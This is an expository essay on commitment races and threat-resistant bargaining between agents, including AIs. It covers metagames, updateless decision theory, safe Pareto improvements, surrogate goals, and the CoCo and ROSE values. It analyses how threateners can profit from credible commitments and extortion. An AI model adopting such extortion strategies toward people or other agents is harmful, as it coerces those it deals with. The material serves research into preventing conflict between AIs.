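Nigel Howard studied policies of this kind long before anyone wrote about commitment races. In *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), he starts with an ordinary game and builds larger games on it, which he calls metagames. In the first metagame, one player chooses a response to each move the other might make. In the second, the other player chooses a response to each policy the first might adopt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the first metagame, but it is an equilibrium of the second. One player copies the other's move, and the other cooperates only if the first has adopted that copying policy.

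The policies of the threat game fit into the same scheme. At the lowest level, the threatener either threatens or doesn't, and the target either pays or doesn't. One level up, the threatener can respond to the target's choice with a policy such as Selective. On the level above that, the target can respond to the threatener's responses with a policy such as Conditional, and it loses because it is now the one responding at the highest level.

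We can let the threatener respond to the target's policy in turn by adding a policy called Adaptive, which leaves alone any target that ignores everyone, threatens all other targets, and punishes any that refuse. Suppose that Conditional targets pay an Adaptive threatener too, since they would lose 10 by refusing. Adaptive then earns 3 against Pay, 3 against Conditional and 0 against Ignore, so no other threatener policy does better against any of these targets. But the target's best response to Adaptive is Ignore, which returns both players to 0.

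So each player in turn adopts a more responsive policy that seems to have no downside, and each time the other player benefits. This is a problem for anyone who expects the more sophisticated agent to win. Howard proved that adding levels stops producing new equilibrium outcomes once each player has had a turn at responding, so further levels don't help. The construction also doesn't determine which player should stop responding.

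### How conflict arises from beliefs

A player that can't see the other's policy has to guess it. A threatener that can't tell which targets will pay gains by choosing Unconditional if more than 25% of them will. A target that can't tell Selective threateners from Unconditional ones does better by ignoring threats if more than 70% of threateners are Selective.

Both conditions can hold at once. Suppose a threatener thinks that 40 per cent of targets will pay, so it expects to gain 0.6 from Unconditional. Suppose the target it meets thinks that 10 per cent of threateners are Unconditional, half are Selective and the rest never threaten anyone, so it expects to lose 1 by ignoring threats and 1.8 by paying. Each adopts the policy that is best given its beliefs, and the threatener ends up with −1 and the target with −10.

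Their beliefs needn't even be mistaken. Suppose half of all threateners can read targets and are Selective, while the other half can't and choose between Unconditional and Never. If exactly a quarter of targets pay, the threateners that can't read targets average 0 under either policy. If three in seven of them choose Unconditional, about 21 per cent of all threateners are Unconditional, and a target loses about 2.1 on average whether it pays or ignores. Everybody knows the true proportions and nobody can gain by switching, yet about one encounter in six ends in mutual conflict.

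This balance is unstable, though. If slightly more targets paid, threatening blindly would become profitable and more threateners would do it, which would lead still more targets to pay. If slightly fewer paid, the reverse would happen until every target refused and nobody made threats. So a population with correct beliefs is more likely to end up in a threat equilibrium or at peace than in constant conflict. Conflict would keep recurring only if the players' beliefs stayed wrong or inconsistent with each other.

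The payoffs also make the two commitments less symmetrical than they look, because the threatener needs less confidence to commit than the target does. A threatener that commits to Unconditional needs to be only 25 per cent sure that the target will give way. A target that commits to Ignore instead of Conditional saves 3 if the threatener responds by leaving it alone, but loses an extra 7 if the threatener doesn't respond, so it needs to be more than 70 per cent sure that the threatener will give way. If the threatener lost 9 instead of 1 by carrying out the threat, it would need to be more than 75 per cent sure of the target.

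Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher on conflict between AIs, thinks many people overlook the difference between a good bet and a good result. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he argues that even very intelligent agents might end up in conflict, although conflict always leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made. An agent has to choose its policy while it is still uncertain about the others, and the best policy at that point may carry some risk of conflict. DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflicts, because aggressive demands are risky and a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. But he thinks people are too confident about this, and for bad reasons.

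One of those reasons is that agents can already use conditional commitments to escape traps like the hot prison. DiGiovanni contrasts such traps, where everyone prefers the same alternative, with bargaining problems, where agents want different efficient outcomes. Agents get better at solving the first kind of problem, which comes from nature, as they become more capable, but the second kind comes from other agents, who also become more capable.

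### Whether wise agents would race

Yudkowsky told Kokotajlo that only agents who respond foolishly to a committed opponent get caught in commitment races. He said his own agent would accept an unfair demand just rarely enough to make the demand unprofitable, and that an opponent couldn't avoid this by committing earlier. He had invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommended the same doubt about commitment races, especially about any argument that the agent with less computing power should win.

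Kokotajlo largely agreed about agents that deserve to be called rational. His argument was about consequentialists in his narrow sense, and an agent that turns down a profitable deal because the demand is unfair isn't one. But he thought people might well build AIs that are consequentialists in this sense. An AI designer who asks experts for an account of rationality will hear about causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or Nash equilibrium, and under all of these an agent makes the best of what others are doing. An AI might also pick up this way of thinking by itself, because it works well when nobody is around to exploit it. By the time the AI could adopt something better, it might already be caught in a race.

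Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem since 2009, and everyone who had worked on it seemed to have got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to generalize this into a decision theory, even an informal one. He found it just as plausible that the solution was for everyone to try to win the commitment races by making the cleverest commitments they could as fast as they could, perhaps with some trading along the way.

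Yudkowsky conceded that there is a basic structural issue that he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have. This weakens the view that rational agents ignore threats of every order. We know how Yudkowsky's wise agent responds to threats, but nobody has written down a procedure that would make an agent respond this way without also making a threatener ignore refusals.

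Kokotajlo suggested looking beyond the usual decision theories. His example was an agent that maximizes expected utility but rejects any plan that it judges would let it be exploited. He acknowledged that a clever adversary might exploit the agent in ways it didn't recognize, but he thought this was manageable unless the adversary was much more intelligent or could simulate the agent in detail. He also suggested that an agent could put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until it had a better theory of bargaining.

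DiGiovanni replied that the rule protects an agent only if potential exploiters respond to it, and they may have adopted their own rule. An exploiter can reason that it will lose bargaining power by compromising with others' demands, so it should make a principle of never compromising. Kokotajlo answered that exploitation means the exploiter benefits, so nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in, although others can still hurt it. DiGiovanni accepted this but thought it trivially true. In the threat game, a target that ignores everyone will never hand over 3, but it may still lose 10.

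He added that an agent that hurts others at a loss to itself isn't necessarily stupid, since it may be carrying out a commitment that was a good bet at the time. This answers Yudkowsky's question about why "stupid" blackmailers would exist. A threatener with a one-in-three chance of being paid does well on average by committing to Unconditional, even though the commitment requires it to carry out punishments at a loss when it isn't paid.

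Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni both thought that fair-minded agents have some advantages in a commitment race, but neither thought these advantages were strong enough to solve the problem. Kokotajlo pointed out that agents have reason to commit to exploiting others only if they expect the others to give in. An agent that expects many others to have defences against exploitation has good reason to leave them alone, since bullying them would waste resources and might lead them to band together. He also expected real agents to start out with such defences, as humans do through evolution and culture.

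Another commenter asked what would happen if an exploiter went up a level and punished opponents more the further their idea of fairness was from its own. An opponent that responded only to incentives would then adopt the exploiter's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently smart agents would play a game in which the player at the higher level wins. He said they would respond in a way that gave nobody a reason to go up a level. The commenter agreed that a superintelligence could do this, but couldn't see why most of them would. Yudkowsky's preference for policies that don't reward going up a level is itself a view about fairness, and other agents might start with different views.

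In his 2023 post, DiGiovanni examines a general version of Yudkowsky's proposal, in which agents commit to a fair demand and reject others' demands in proportion to how unfair they are. He thinks this solves the problem completely only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy, or if an agent that adopts it can count on the others to respond with fair demands. He doubts the second condition because an agent with this policy deliberately avoids responding to its opponents, so it shouldn't be sure that they will respond to it.

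The first would follow if agents' decisions were so closely linked that each could reason as if it were choosing for all of them. DiGiovanni doubts that sharing a decision theory would be enough. Two agents with the same theory might still describe a situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in calculating. We also shouldn't expect one bargaining method to beat all others, because how well a method works depends on whom an agent meets. Agents that have dealt with different opponents may have learned different methods.

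### Whether updateless agents need to race

Updateless decision theory seems to remove the need to rush into commitments. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what situation it was in, so it doesn't have to think of every useful commitment in advance. When a threat arrives, it can work out what it would have wanted to commit to and do that. DiGiovanni agrees that this might prevent some mistakes. Suppose two agents would clash only because one of them had never thought of some impartial way of dividing things. If that agent is updateless and open to new ideas, it can still adopt that way of dividing them.

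But updateless agents can still end up in conflict. Suppose a threatener initially thought the target had a 40 per cent chance of giving way, while the target initially thought the threatener had an 80 per cent chance of giving way. By the thresholds above, the threatener's best policy is Unconditional and the target's is Ignore. When they meet, each can read the other accurately and see that its own estimate was wrong. Neither changes its policy, because given its initial beliefs, a policy of backing down after such a discovery would have looked worse. DiGiovanni compares this to a simultaneous game of Chicken, in which each driver decides whether to swerve based on their own expectations.

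Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) traces the difficulty to a trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns about others can make the best of more situations, but others may notice this dependence and exploit it, as an Unconditional threatener exploits Conditional. In a comment on that post, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid learning things. He argued that such an agent just reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted, so the information can't harm it.

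Soto agreed, and said he was concerned with how far agents should let information affect their actions. Agents have to settle this using the beliefs they start with, and no rule gives the right answer for all starting beliefs. So updateless agents with different starting beliefs may choose policies that clash. He also thought updateless agents might do badly in complicated environments, where their early beliefs leave out a lot that matters.

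Another commenter proposed a compromise in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but acts on the results of its own calculations. It would then never have a reason to stop thinking, and races would end sensibly. Soto replied that this would work well if everyone did it, and that he would do it himself if he were sure of the others, but that some agents might gain by refusing to adjust to what they had calculated about their opponents. An agent that adopts the compromise becomes something like Conditional as soon as it can calculate that a threatener is Unconditional.

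Many people find it hard to believe that superintelligent agents would fail at this. Soto answers that greater intelligence makes only some tasks easier. A better Go player can more easily beat a given opponent, but not a copy of itself. As agents become more intelligent, they get better at finding ways to cooperate, and also at finding ways to get a little more than their share. They may improve faster at cooperating, but Soto thinks this assumption needs its own argument.

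### Thinking first and looking later

*The Commitment Races problem* has drawn more direct replies. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents (here, artificial superintelligences, or ASIs) have plenty of time to think, because an agent has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment but can choose when to look. It can therefore spend as long as it likes working out a sensible commitment before making it and looking.

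Two agents that do this may still demand slightly too much between them. The author imagines that each commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51. Each punishment triggers a smaller one in return, and both agents end up with 47 per cent. If each demanded 60 per cent under the same rules, each would end up with 20 per cent. The waste is three times the overlap between their demands, so agents that judge each other well lose little.

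The threat game doesn't allow such small mistakes. The target either pays or refuses, so the two players lose 11 units whenever their commitments clash. The pie rules help only where the players can make demands of any size and punish in proportion.

Four days after publishing the post, the author found a more serious flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, and yield to any opponent that had bound itself before realizing that the agent would make this exception. The exception seems to have no downside, because it avoids conflicts with agents that are already committed and excludes everyone it might have encouraged to commit. But it is a cautious version of Conditional, and a threatener that binds itself early, without knowing that this will work, still gets its payoff of 3.

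A commenter had already suggested an answer. If an agent makes itself as unresponsive as a rock in order to win, refusing the rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become one, even though the agent can no longer change its mind. Hiding the rock's origin doesn't help, because if most rocks that make demands began as unfair bargainers, others will suspect all of them and refuse. The author came to think that this might be a better account than his own, but he wasn't sure. The refusal can only have an effect if the agent anticipated it when deciding to become a rock, and a simple agent might not be able to predict how a more complicated one would respond.

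### Making conflict cheaper

Even if we can't be sure of preventing clashes between commitments, we may still be able to make them less harmful. In 2021 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a method for this called safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is true however the parties would otherwise have behaved, so they can accept it without agreeing on what is fair or who is likely to back down.

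In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, people send representatives to play a game for them without knowing how the representatives will play it. But the people can instruct them to play a different game with the same structure, in which each outcome is at least as good for everyone as the corresponding outcome of the original game. This works if the representatives play the new game as they would have played the original.

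The shopkeeper whose window a man threatens to smash can do something similar. Suppose she hangs a worthless plank beside the window and resolves to treat a threat to the plank as she would have treated a threat to the window. The man agrees to threaten the plank instead. If she would have paid him, she still pays, and the payoffs are unchanged. If she would have refused, he breaks the plank. She loses nothing instead of 10, and he loses perhaps 0.5 instead of 1, because he doesn't cut his hand. Neither is ever worse off, and both are better off whenever he would otherwise have smashed the window.

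Protecting the plank is a surrogate goal, one that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the agent really cares about. Tobias Baumann, who developed the idea, suggested that an AI might be made to care about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact diameter. An extorter could then threaten to make the sphere, and carrying out the threat would harm nobody.

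For the arrangement to work, shopkeepers have to keep paying as often as before. Suppose the man threatens everyone and 40 per cent of shopkeepers would have paid him to spare their windows. He earns 0.6 per visit by threatening windows and 0.9 by threatening planks, so he is happy to switch. But the shopkeepers now lose nothing by refusing. If this leads only 20 per cent to pay, he earns 0.2 per visit from planks, which is less than he would have earned by threatening windows. If he foresees this, he won't agree to the arrangement.

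The planks also work only if he makes threats just where he would have made them before. Planks are cheaper for him to break than windows, so threatening everyone becomes profitable if more than one shopkeeper in seven will pay, instead of one in four. If one in five would pay, he would not have threatened any windows, but he will now threaten planks. The shopkeepers then lose 0.6 each on average, when without the planks they would have lost nothing.

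Neither side can easily prove that it is keeping to these conditions. DiGiovanni illustrates the difficulty using a related proposal by Yudkowsky, in which two bargainers retreat through a series of slightly worse offers until they meet. He imagines an AI called Clippy, which doesn't share human values, bargaining with one called Friendly, which does. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a destructive conflict. It refuses to take part in the procedure because it expects that if both agreed to it, Friendly would have less to fear and would demand more. Friendly could promise not to demand more than it would have without the procedure. But it would then have to prove what it would have demanded, which is harder than proving its current commitments.

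In 2024 DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied agents that don't need to agree on an arrangement beforehand. The agents submit programs that can read each other, and a program may offer to renegotiate if the two are heading for conflict. Under fairly mild assumptions about its beliefs, each agent prefers a program that will renegotiate, at least up to the lowest payoff the agent could get in any efficient outcome. If all the agents use such programs, each is guaranteed at least that payoff. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also proved that renegotiation can't guarantee anything better.

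In the threat game, the efficient outcomes run from peace, where both players get 0, to full payment, where the threatener gets 3 and the target gets −3. Each player is guaranteed at least its worst payoff in this range, which is 0 for the threatener and −3 for the target. This is a large improvement on −1 and −10, and the players can get it without settling which of them was right to stand firm. But a target that refuses may end up no better off than one that pays.

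The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, argues in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) that the ability to make credible commitments would let AIs cooperate in cases where they otherwise couldn't, but might also let several of them lock in incompatible demands. In the debate with Kokotajlo, DiGiovanni favoured leaving the choice of bargaining strategy to AIs more capable than we are, and ensuring that something like safe Pareto improvements is in place before they begin to bargain.

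These methods still leave the players to decide who gets the 3 units, and they can make threats more attractive. If renegotiation guarantees the threatener at least 0 when the target refuses, a threatener playing Unconditional never earns less than it would by playing Never, and it earns more on average if there is any chance that the target will pay. The assumptions about beliefs set this danger aside by requiring that no agent expect its willingness to renegotiate to make others more demanding. A target that does expect this has a reason to ensure that a threatener it refuses ends up worse off than if it had made no threat.

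## The view that responses should leave threats without profit

A target can make threats unprofitable without refusing all of them, as long as it refuses often enough that the threatener does worse on average than if it had made no threat. A threatener that can predict the target then has no reason to threaten it. If one threatens it anyway, the target still gives in some of the time, so it avoids some of the punishment.

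### Giving in just rarely enough

The rule is easiest to follow in the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder that considers an even split fair could reject anything below $5, and the proposer would then do best to offer $5. But if the proposer offers $4 anyway, out of stubbornness or because it has a different idea of fairness, both get nothing.

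Yudkowsky described a better response in his online story *planecrash*. The responder accepts the $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so it expects slightly less than $5 (5/6 of $6) and would have done better to offer an even split. The responder gets about $3.33 on average instead of nothing. If the offer is only $1, the proposer would keep $9, so the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/9. At exactly 5/6 or 5/9, the proposer would expect the same $5 from the unfair offer as from an even split. The probability of acceptance should also fall further below these limits as the demand grows, so that a proposer who insists on being unfair does better to be only slightly unfair.

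One reader suggested accepting each offer with a probability equal to the fraction of the money offered. This also makes an even split the proposer's best choice, but the responder turns down half of all fair offers. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts as often as possible without making unfair offers profitable.

In 2024 Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI and decision theory, applied the rule to threats in general. Suppose the threatener gets *g* if the target gives in, *r* if the target refuses, and *b* without making a threat. If the target gives in with probability *p*, the threatener expects *pg* + (1 − *p*)*r* from making the threat. This is less than *b* when *p* is below (*b* − *r*) / (*g* − *r*).

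Samin's example is a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. If the drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gets 2 on average, which Samin takes as the fair result. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves. Committing therefore beats the fair result only if the other driver swerves more than 102/105 of the time, or about 97.1 per cent, so Samin's driver swerves 97 per cent of the time. The committed opponent then averages 1.85, less than it would get by tossing the coin. Samin's driver loses about 4 on average. It would lose 1 if it always swerved and 100 if it never did.

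The rule can leave unfair offers profitable if the proposer can try again. Suppose a responder accepts a 9–1 split half the time and considers only fair offers after a rejection. A proposer can open with 9–1 and fall back on 5–5, which earns it $7 on average. A responder can prevent this by rejecting every first offer from such a proposer, explaining the rule, and then making its next random choice final. But people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, for instance because their alternative turned out worse than they thought. Nobody in the discussion of Samin's proposal had a rule that would reopen negotiations in those cases without also rewarding bluffs.

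### Two ideas of what is fair

Yudkowsky published the underlying idea in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over four rounds, each agent earns 12 from mutual cooperation or 8 from mutual defection.

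Now suppose one agent will cooperate in only three of the rounds, and only if the other cooperates in all four. The first would get 14 and the second 9. Yudkowsky thinks the second agent should refuse, even though 9 is better than the 8 it would get by refusing, because if it agreed, everyone who could read its code would offer it only this deal.

He was more interested in an opponent that sincerely believes a fair result is 13 for itself and 11 for the agent. If the agent accepts 11, it gives others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But it can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 and its opponent 11, because the opponent would have had 12 under the even split. The opponent can accept for the same reason, since it thinks the agent should have had 11. So each can agree to a result it considers unfair, as long as it thinks the other also got less than it should have. In the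 2013 version, the agents need to find a suitable inferior deal. When the game doesn't offer one, accepting at random creates one.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a variant in the comments, in which each agent gets what the *other* considers its fair share. The agents would then get 11 and 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But an agent's payoff would no longer depend on what it claims, so it would lose nothing by claiming more at the other's expense. Another commenter imagined "pirates", who choose whatever is worse for the other side when their own payoff is unaffected. Armstrong's variant lacks even the tiny penalty for unfair claims that would restrain them.

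*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes Yudkowsky's idea. Each agent specifies the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. From the outcomes that every agent has specified, they choose one that no other improves on for everyone. In one example, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would get 1 from full cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. Each lets the other have at most 0.8, minus a tenth of the amount by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. Although their claims are incompatible, the best outcome that both accept gives them about 0.77 each.

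### One payment in four

In the threat game, the threatener gets 3 if the target pays, −1 if it has to punish and 0 if it makes no threat. A threat therefore breaks even on average if the target pays with probability 1/4. If the probability is just under 1/4, a threat earns slightly less than 0 on average, so a threatener that reads the target's policy makes no threat.

An Unconditional threatener threatens the target anyway. The target then loses 3 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise, for an average loss of 8.25, compared with 3 if it always paid. However, the policy deters every threatener that would threaten a reliable payer but can see that threatening this target is unprofitable. Each of those would have made the target lose 3, so the policy is better than Pay if there are more than seven of them for every four Unconditional threateners. Ignore is better than Pay only if there are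 more than seven for every three.

Random payment also saves the target an average of 1.75 compared with Ignore against an Unconditional threatener. The saving is small because the threatener loses so little by punishing in this game. If the threatener lost 9 by punishing, the target could pay three times in four and would lose 4.75 on average. If the threatener lost nothing, any chance of payment would make threats profitable. The target therefore has to know how much the threatener loses by punishing. If it assumes a loss of 1 and the true loss is 0.5, paying a quarter of the time gives the threatener an average profit of 0.375. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in.

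The target must also make its random choice only once. If a threatener can repeat its demand before punishing, and the target chooses afresh each time, there is about a 58 per cent chance that it will have paid by the third demand. If the choice is to refuse, the target must follow through, even though paying would save it 7. This is no easier than it is for a functional agent to refuse once it holds a blackmail letter.

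A less obvious problem arises when threateners can't read individual targets and know only how often targets pay overall. Suppose a fifth of all targets always pay. If the rest follow Ignore, threatening everyone loses 0.2 per encounter, so threateners give up. If the rest pay a quarter of the time, 40 per cent of all threats succeed, and threatening everyone earns 0.6 per encounter. Each random payer pays rarely enough to deter a threatener that could identify it, but together they make threats profitable. They would do better to refuse every time until the targets that always pay became rare.

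### Boulders and animals

Samin thinks a target should respond in the same way even if the threatener is a stone with "Threat" written on it, meaning a player whose behaviour is fixed and whose payoffs are known. He expects people to throw fewer stones at a target that looks only at what the stone will do, and not at whether the stone could have done otherwise.

Wei Dai objected that drivers swerve to avoid a rolling boulder, or an animal too stupid to think about how they will respond. If a target gives way to both, other agents have a reason to look like boulders, or to avoid reasoning about their opponents at all. Dai also asked whether anyone could state logical decision theory precisely enough to derive Samin's conclusions. Another participant recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party, about a year earlier, that this was an open problem.

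Samin replied that it depends on why the boulder is there. A natural boulder would have rolled down the hill whatever drivers tend to do, so a driver who follows logical decision theory swerves. But if somebody became a boulder because they expected some drivers to swerve, that is a threat, and the driver doesn't simply give way, even if that person never considered this driver in particular. If some agents can turn into animals and the driver can't tell which animals are agents, it can sometimes use a tranquillizer gun instead of swerving.

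This reply gives the target a sensible aim, but it requires knowledge of the threatener's history. If the target can't tell whether the thing that will punish refusal is a natural hazard or an agent imitating one, it has to treat both alike. Giving in no more than a quarter of the time makes imitation unprofitable, but the target then loses an extra 5.25 for every natural hazard it meets. This is worthwhile only if it deters at least seven imitators for every four natural hazards. Where natural hazards are common and imitators are rare, the target should give in, and the few imitators will profit.

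### Bargaining with the power to harm

In each of these examples, the rule assumes a payoff that the threatener should get if it makes no threat. This payoff was 5 in the Ultimatum Game, 2 in Chicken and 0 in the threat game. Some theories of bargaining derive the payoff from the game itself, and in several of the oldest it depends on how much harm each side could do.

John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining takes as given what each side gets if they fail to agree. In his 1953 version, the players' own threats determine this. Each player first commits to a threat that it will carry out if there is no agreement. They then apply the 1950 solution, using the results of the two threats as the fallback, so each player chooses its threat for its effect on the bargain. Game theorists call these variable threats.

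The theory becomes simpler if the players can make binding agreements and pay each other money. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that all the major solutions then give the same result. The players do whatever earns the most in total and divide the gain over the fallback equally, so a player that is ahead in the fallback stays ahead by the same margin in the final deal. Each player therefore chooses the threat that puts it as far ahead as possible, or as little behind.

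Kalai and Kalai call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. They split the game, in which the two players' payoffs are *A* and *B*, into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players get (*A* + *B*)/2 and choose the outcome that maximizes it. In the competitive part, the first player gets (*A* − *B*)/2, the second gets the negative of that, and each tries to maximize its own payoff. A player's CoCo value is the sum of its results from the two parts.

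Their example has two hot-dog vendors, who each take a cart to the airport, where there are 80 customers, or to the beach, where there are 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1. If they go to the same place, they share the customers equally.

| | Second vendor at the airport | Second vendor at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First vendor at the airport** | ($120, $40) | ($240, $200) |
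| **First vendor at the beach** | ($600, $80) | ($300, $100) |

The two vendors earn the most in total, $680, if the first goes to the beach and the second to the airport. Half of this is $340. In the competitive part, both do best to choose the beach, where the first vendor is $200 ahead. Adding half of that lead to $340 gives the first vendor a CoCo value of $440, and subtracting it gives the second $240. The first vendor therefore takes the beach and pays the second $160 to stay away.

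Now suppose the second vendor finds a way to spoil $200 worth of the first vendor's stock at no cost to itself. The first vendor's lead in the competitive part falls from $200 to $0, and both vendors get $340. The second vendor gains $100 without spoiling anything. If it could spoil $400 worth, it would gain $200.

In the longer *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai defend the CoCo value as a recommendation to an arbitrator. They point out that folk theorems for games with commitments leave very many equilibria, so a theory needs a way to select one. The CoCo value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms: the players' total must be as large as possible; a player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every cell must receive the higher value; a fixed bonus to one player must raise that player's value by exactly the amount of the bonus; adding a strategy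 that only mixes existing ones must change nothing; and giving a player an extra strategy must never lower that player's value.

This way of selecting an equilibrium favours threateners. If we treat the payoffs in the threat game as money, the best total is 0, so the players gain nothing by cooperating. By choosing Unconditional, the threatener stays at least 6 ahead of the target. The threatener's CoCo value is half of that lead, 3, which means full payment. If the threatener could also choose to punish the target whatever the target did, it would be 9 ahead, and the target would have to pay 4.5.

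### Dropping an axiom

Diffractor, a pseudonymous decision theory researcher, looked for a bargaining solution that doesn't reward people for inventing new ways to hurt each other. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor traces the problem to the last of the five axioms, under which an extra option can never lower a player's value. But in a game of Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If that driver is given a steering wheel, the opponent can reasonably ask the driver to swerve sometimes, so the extra option makes the driver worse off.

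The proof that the CoCo value is unique depends on ruling out responses that leave threats without profit. In the threat game, the proof starts with a threatener that can only punish. The target would pay a lot to stop it, as it might pay to divert a flood. The proof then gives the threatener the option of leaving the target alone. Under one of the proof's axioms, an extra option can't reduce what a player receives, so the target must pay a threatener that chooses to punish as much as it would pay one that had no choice.

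Diffractor's first idea was to restrict the fallback to equilibria, so that nobody could base its bargaining position on a threat it would rather not carry out. The players could coordinate on one equilibrium using a shared random signal. But there are usually many equilibria. In the threat game, (Unconditional, Pay) is one and peace is another, so the proposal doesn't settle whether the target should pay. A commenter objected that an updateless agent chooses in advance what it will do if talks fail, so it may carry out a threat even when doing so hurts it. Anyone who dismisses such threats as insincere is assuming that agents reconsider once talks have failed.

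Diffractor's next proposal was the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. It averages the results of letting each player go first, instead of looking for a fallback that treats both players alike. The first player commits to a move, expecting the second to choose whatever reply suits it best, but can pay the second to do something else. The second player can then propose any better plan, as long as the first gets as much as it could have extracted. The second player keeps the rest.

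Suppose the first hot-dog vendor goes first and takes the beach. The second would earn $100 by following it there and $80 at the airport, so the first pays it $20 to go to the airport. That leaves the first with $580 and the second with $100. If the second vendor goes first instead, it also takes the beach. The first would earn $300 there and $240 at the airport, so the second could pay it $60 to choose the airport and keep $140 of its own $200. But the first vendor can do better by offering to take the beach itself and guarantee the second a total of $140 for going to the airport, which leaves the first with $540. Averaging the two cases gives the first vendor $560 and the second $120.

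The ability to spoil $200 worth of stock doesn't change this. If the second vendor moves first and spoils the first vendor's stock at whichever location they choose, the first vendor earns $100 at the beach and $40 at the airport. The first vendor still needs $60 to prefer the airport, so the second vendor can't extract any more than before. Diffractor proved more generally that all the ROSE values stay the same if every player can also destroy any finite amount of any other player's payoff, alongside any other move and without reducing their own payoff. The result holds for any number of players, even if some can destroy much more than others.

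This also connects to Yudkowsky's idea about fairness. Each vendor can regard the case where it goes first as the fair one. The first vendor then thinks the second should get no more than $100, and the second thinks the first should get no more than $540. If each holds the other to that limit, as in Armstrong's variant, the first gets $540, the second gets $100, and they waste $40. If they split the $40 equally instead, they reach the ROSE value.

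Diffractor isn't yet convinced that ROSE is the only reasonable solution of this kind. A few simple axioms single it out in games where one player can do nothing except pay the other. Diffractor has a similar proof for two-player games in which both can act, but it relies on less obvious axioms. Where the players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions, which leaves them to bargain over which one to use.

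### Threats that depend on the target's behaviour

Diffractor's theorem covers harm that falls on a player whatever it does. Most threats aren't like this, because the threatener promises to spare anyone who complies. Suppose the second vendor commits to the beach and will spoil $60 worth of stock only if the first vendor comes there too. The first vendor now expects $240 in either place, so the second no longer has to pay it to choose the airport and can extract $200 instead of $140. The second vendor's ROSE value rises from $120 to $150.

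Diffractor acknowledges this weakness, but its effect is limited. The second vendor gains $30 and can't gain more by threatening to spoil $200 or $400 worth of stock. Under ROSE, a threat pays according to what the threatener gets out of it, whereas under the CoCo value it pays according to how much it would hurt.

The threat in the threat game is of this type, because the threatener's Unconditional policy punishes only targets that refuse, which makes it conditional in Diffractor's sense. If the threatener goes first, it chooses Unconditional and gets 3. If the target goes first, it chooses Ignore and loses nothing. The ROSE value is the average, so the threatener gets 1.5 and the target loses 1.5. If we also let the threatener punish the target whatever the target does, the threatener's CoCo value rises from 3 to 4.5, but its ROSE value stays at 1.5. So ROSE removes the reward for the pointless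 threat but still gives the threatener half of what it demands with the useful one. Diffractor noticed more generally that if both sides become skilled enough at conditional threats, the result approaches a coin toss over which side wins outright.

Diffractor later wrote in a comment that a new candidate solution avoided the problem, then added that it didn't. In the same comment, Diffractor wrote that another candidate provably avoided the problem but still needed a lot of work. The comment doesn't define that candidate or include a proof. Diffractor has also asked whether anyone can prove that no solution could avoid the problem.

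### Threateners who don't care about profit

A target can combine a theory of fair division with Yudkowsky's rule by setting the threatener's fair share at what the threatener would have had without the threat. The table shows the highest probability with which the target can then pay the full 3, and the target's average loss against an Unconditional threatener.

| Fair share for the threatener | Highest chance of paying | Target's average loss |
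|---|---|---|
| 0, the baseline | 1/4 | 8.25 |
| 1.5, the ROSE value | 5/8 | 5.63 |
| 3, the CoCo value | 1 | 3 |

The more the target concedes in principle, the less it suffers from a threatener that won't back down, but the more threats it attracts. A target that adopts the ROSE value lets a threatener earn almost 1.5 more than it would by leaving the target alone. To make all threats unprofitable, the target has to use the baseline, and then three in four of its encounters with Unconditional threateners end in mutual conflict.

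None of these policies deters a threatener that has already committed itself, or one that punishes refusal regardless of profit. Yudkowsky's rule works only if the threatener's policy depends, at some point, on what it expects to gain. If the threatener enjoys punishing enough to get more from a refusal than it would have had at the baseline, the threat is profitable even against a target that never gives in.

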